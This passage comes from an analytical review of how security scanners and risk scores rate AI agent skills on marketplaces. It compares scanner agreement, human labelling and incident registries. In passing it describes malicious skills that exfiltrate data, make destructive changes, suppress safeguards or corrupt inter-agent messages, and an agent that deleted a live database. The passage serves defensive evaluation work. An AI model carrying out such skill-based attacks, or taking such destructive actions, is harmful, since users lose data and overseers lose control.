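The two measures are clearly related, though this may be partly because the same model scored both from the same files. But the top two exposure levels contain 1,306 benign skills and only 315 flagged ones, so a marketplace that removed every flagged skill would keep four-fifths of the most exposed. Both measures can still be right, since a backup skill that reads and uploads all of a user's files is highly exposed even if its author is honest.

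Capability and exposure also differ. Of the 6,309 skills in the study, 4,431 had an elevated capability and 3,128 had an exposure score of exactly zero, so at least 1,250 had both. Pandey and colleagues explain that a skill with one narrow capability and nothing to extend its reach scores at the bottom of the scale. A buyer could easily misread that zero to mean the skill can't do anything. Combinations of capabilities are more informative. For example, 628 skills met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

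The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On ClawHub, 65.6% of skills count as risky, meaning they have at least medium exposure or a risk found in their files, compared with 39.0% on skillsmp. But signs of malicious intent are more common on skillsmp (6.6%) than on ClawHub (3.6%).

### How far to trust these figures

When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict. Most of the changes were in skills already near a threshold, but two went from benign to flagged. The researchers estimate that benign verdicts are about 98% consistent. If that rate held for all 5,971 benign skills, a second scan would flag about 120 of them, about a third as many as the 338 flagged the first time.

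Human reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that had been classified as benign and found no missed threats. This makes it likely that fewer than 2.1% of the skills classified as benign, or about 125, are threats. The reviewers had not finished checking the 338 flagged skills, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because the scanner's scoring rubric is proprietary and the researchers withhold the names of the skills, so nobody else can scan the same set. No third party has evaluated the rubric, and the researchers had no external ground truth to compare it with. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The finding that many benign skills are highly exposed is plausible, but the exact figure of 1,306 depends on one company's scanner.

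### Reading a skill and running it

Pandey and colleagues also counted how many skills each method flagged, by reading the files (static analysis) or by running the skill.

| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| **Either method** | **336** | **3,339** |

Both methods found a risk in 978 skills, only 29% of those where either did. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would have had about 703 in common, so their agreement is better than chance but not by much.

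The methods may agree so little because they detect different things. If they measured the same property, such low agreement would count heavily against them. Suppose the invoice skill downloads an unchecked program only when an invoice is in a foreign currency. Anyone who reads the instructions can see this, but a test run with domestic invoices won't reveal it. Another skill's instructions might look harmless, and only a run would show that a script copies a private file to a shared folder.

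The types of problem found support this explanation. Reading the skills identified 703 that relied on unvetted outside components, while running them identified one. Running them identified 730 in which a problem could spread beyond the component where it began, compared with 526 for reading. If the methods were noisy measurements of a single property, the more sensitive one should find more of every type of problem, but here each method found more of one type.

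Errors probably also account for some of the disagreement. One run uses only a few of the routes through a skill's code. Half the skills could run shell commands, for example, but the researchers saw only 518 (8%) do so. Most skills also had no control run, in which the agent does the same work without the skill. In the smaller group that had one, the agent used a shell and read its environment settings even in the control runs, so some behaviour that looks like the skill's may be the agent's own.

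### Three scanners on one marketplace

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, which look mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model, examines the actions a skill's instructions call for and how much authority they give the agent.

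SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 468 were flagged by all three. The table shows the agreement between each pair of scanners. Overlap is the number of skills both scanners flagged divided by the number that either flagged. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

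| Pair | Flagged by both | Expected by chance | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analyser | 586 | 343 | 6.5% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 9.4% | 0.045 |
| Static analyser and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 10.4% | 0.082 |

For comparison, the risk flags from reading and running skills in Pandey's study have a kappa of about 0.19.

Some of the disagreement in Koc's study is unavoidable because SkillSpector flags many more skills than the other scanners. It flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, but their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if it had flagged all of them. Similarly, 81.9% of flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner, but in nine out of ten of those cases the scanner was SkillSpector. VirusTotal and the static analyser flag similar numbers of skills, so this imbalance affects their comparison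 less, and their agreement is still very low.

Koc and colleagues also think the scanners detect different things. ClawHub's own automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it classified as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. This pattern makes sense if malware is in the files and excessive authority is in the instructions. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the review uses the scanners' results as inputs. The researchers work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they are not neutral about SkillSpector or ClawHub.

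A SkillSpector flag doesn't always mean wrongdoing. One skill got the maximum score of 100 for copying meeting notes to local files with the user's own login. The ClawHub review considered it clean because it openly did what it said. The score describes what the user is accepting, much as exposure does in Pandey's study.

Other flags may be false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that five scanners together flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills on another marketplace, but all five agreed on only 33. They then had a language model examine the GitHub project around each of 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That figure may be too low, because the model saw just a few hundred lines from each project and an attacker could put a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project. But many of the flagged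 skills were consistent with their projects, which suggests that agreement between two scanners is not strong evidence of malice.

### Comparing scanners with known answers

Researchers can distinguish a scanner's blind spots from its errors by testing it on skills whose contents they already know. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), which paired harmful skills with harmless versions, Cisco's scanner caught every skill designed to steal data, but it missed half of those that made destructive changes and all of those that suppressed safeguards. This is good evidence that a scanner can reliably catch one type of harm and miss another entirely.

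Someone has to decide the correct label for a real skill. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two experienced security analysts independently label 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing the scanners' results, then resolve their disagreements. The percentages below refer to the 276 skills from which these 180 were sampled.

| Scanner | Share of the analysts' concerns it flagged | Share of its flags the analysts confirmed |
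|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analyser | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The analysts also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. In Pandey's study, human readers found nothing wrong with any of 140 benign skills. The two studies used different samples and different criteria. Pandey's reviewers looked for missed threats, while Xiong and Zhang counted any definite concern that deserved human review. Human judgements, like scanner results, are not interchangeable when they measure different things.

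People can agree well when they use the same rubric. In a study by Aviv and colleagues, eight raters using AIVSS gave the same severity label as the original assessment in 92.5% of their ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98 because the test covered only 25 threats. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found no correction for chance agreement in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents.

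### How to test whether a score predicts attacks

Agreement among raters doesn't establish predictive validity, and low agreement doesn't rule it out, since two scanners could each predict a different type of attack. A direct test would compare scores with later attacks:

1. Researchers fix the scoring rule, score a large number of agents and keep a copy of each version.
2. For a year, say, other people record attacks on those agents without knowing the scores.
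3. The researchers match each attacked agent (a case) with a similar one that has no recorded attack (a control).
4. They count how often the attacked agent had the higher score.

An uninformative score would be higher for the attacked agent in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a score that was right 55 times would be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires nearly 400 pairs.

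The controls have to match the cases in popularity. In Pandey's study, the share of ClawHub skills that carried a risk rose from 62.4% among the least downloaded to 69.6% among the most downloaded. Attackers probably prefer popular skills too. Without matching, a score could seem to predict attacks only because popular skills do more. To justify the extra work of scoring, the score should also predict attacks better than a simple rule, such as checking for the lethal trifecta.

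Researchers could save time by starting with known attacks and scoring archived versions of the agents, much as Allodi and Massacci used past exploitation to test CVSS. The scorer must not know which agents were attacked, which is harder to ensure when the scorer is a language model, because its training data may include reports of the attacks.

Results from one period may also not hold in the next. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features of skills, such as downloads and number of files, predicted which skills would stay on ClawHub. Skills with more downloads were less likely to remain in the March data but more likely to remain in the June data. None of the seven relationships passed all of the study's checks. Staying listed is a different outcome from being attacked, but a score tuned to last year's attacks could become unreliable in the same way.

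### The closest existing studies

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a score of agents or skills. The closest study, *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated attacks on teams of agents. The researchers ranked the channels through which agents message one another, combining the team's layout with how its accuracy changes when a channel is removed or its messages are replaced with filler. They then corrupted the messages on one channel at a time and recorded whether the team reached the wrong decision.

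In a customer service task, the top 10% of channels accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks. Choosing channels at random would have covered 15.5%, and choosing them with full knowledge of the results would have covered 39.6%. The random figure is above 10% because the method rounds up to a whole channel, so in a team with four channels it selects a quarter of them.

This is real evidence that the ranking is predictive, since it came from ordinary runs and the researchers tested it on different tasks. But the test was not completely independent, because they had dropped two possible ingredients of the ranking, partly because these added little to attack coverage in customer service. The study also assumes that the attacker can already corrupt a channel. Li and colleagues call the resulting harm "criticality" and use "exposure" to mean whether an attacker can reach the channel at all. Their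 ranking therefore can't predict which teams criminals will attack.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared its severity score for AI threats with the recorded costs of 87 real incidents. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the comparison was made after the incidents, covered AI systems in general and had no controls. It may show that the score can be used to distinguish expensive incidents from cheap ones, but it doesn't show that the score can predict which systems will have an incident.

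A related test of usefulness gives a reason for caution. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared scores based on the text of 62 skills with how much those skills improved an agent's performance, and found a correlation of about −0.02. A sample this small can't rule out a modest correlation, but there was no sign that well-written skills worked better. Results can also depend on which agent uses the skill. *SkillAudit* (2026) tested the same set of suspected flaws with several agents and found that some categories of skill were exploitable only with the more capable agents, so a security score for a skill would need to specify the agent.

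### Why attack records are scarce and biased

A predictive test needs hundreds of recorded attacks, and public sources contain few. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 separate events from 2022 to September 2026, found by searching 17 types of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and the press. Of these, 285 were flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those caused harm. The registry lists EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Another 110 events were attacks or attempted attacks outside research, and 92 of those caused harm. The remaining 92 events were failures with no attacker, such as an agent that deleted a live database.

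The registry also doesn't record how much each agent is used, so an agent with ten listed incidents may have a hundred times as many users as an agent with two. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their data to estimate failure rates.

Among events in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems caused harm, compared with 8% of those involving systems that need human approval. This difference may reflect how people discovered the events more than how dangerous autonomy is, so it may not support the autonomy factor in AIVSS. Only two events in the human-approval group came from outside research, compared with 33 in the autonomous group. The rest are mostly researchers' reports and demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone.

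A few prolific publishers also affect the measured rate of harm. Real harm occurred in 24% of events in which a generative system acted, but in 31% when a single website is excluded and 40% without the ten largest sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Vulnerability records may also overrepresent serious flaws, because people may be more likely to publish them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed only 24 flaws in software for connecting agents to tools, 21 of them High or Critical.

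According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies that invest more in detecting abuse find and report more of it. Better detection can therefore make a company look worse, while an agent with poor monitoring might end up among the controls because nobody noticed the attack. A marketplace may also respond to a high score by removing a skill, or its author may fix it, before the predicted attack happens. The score would then look like a false alarm in the data even though it had helped prevent an attack.

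Even the basic facts of an incident can be uncertain. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents. One was reported in a headline as an agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error. Automated coders agreed fairly well on whether an incident had an attacker (kappa 0.88), but less well on the agent's decision (0.65). No standard form exists for reporting agent security incidents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), so reports may omit details that a researcher needs to calculate a score.

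If researchers wait for an attack, the version they need to score may no longer be available. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped providing users' comments. Only 276 skills had both a complete archived copy and matching results from all three scanners. Hosted agents are even harder to preserve, because a provider can replace the model without giving outsiders a copy of the old one.
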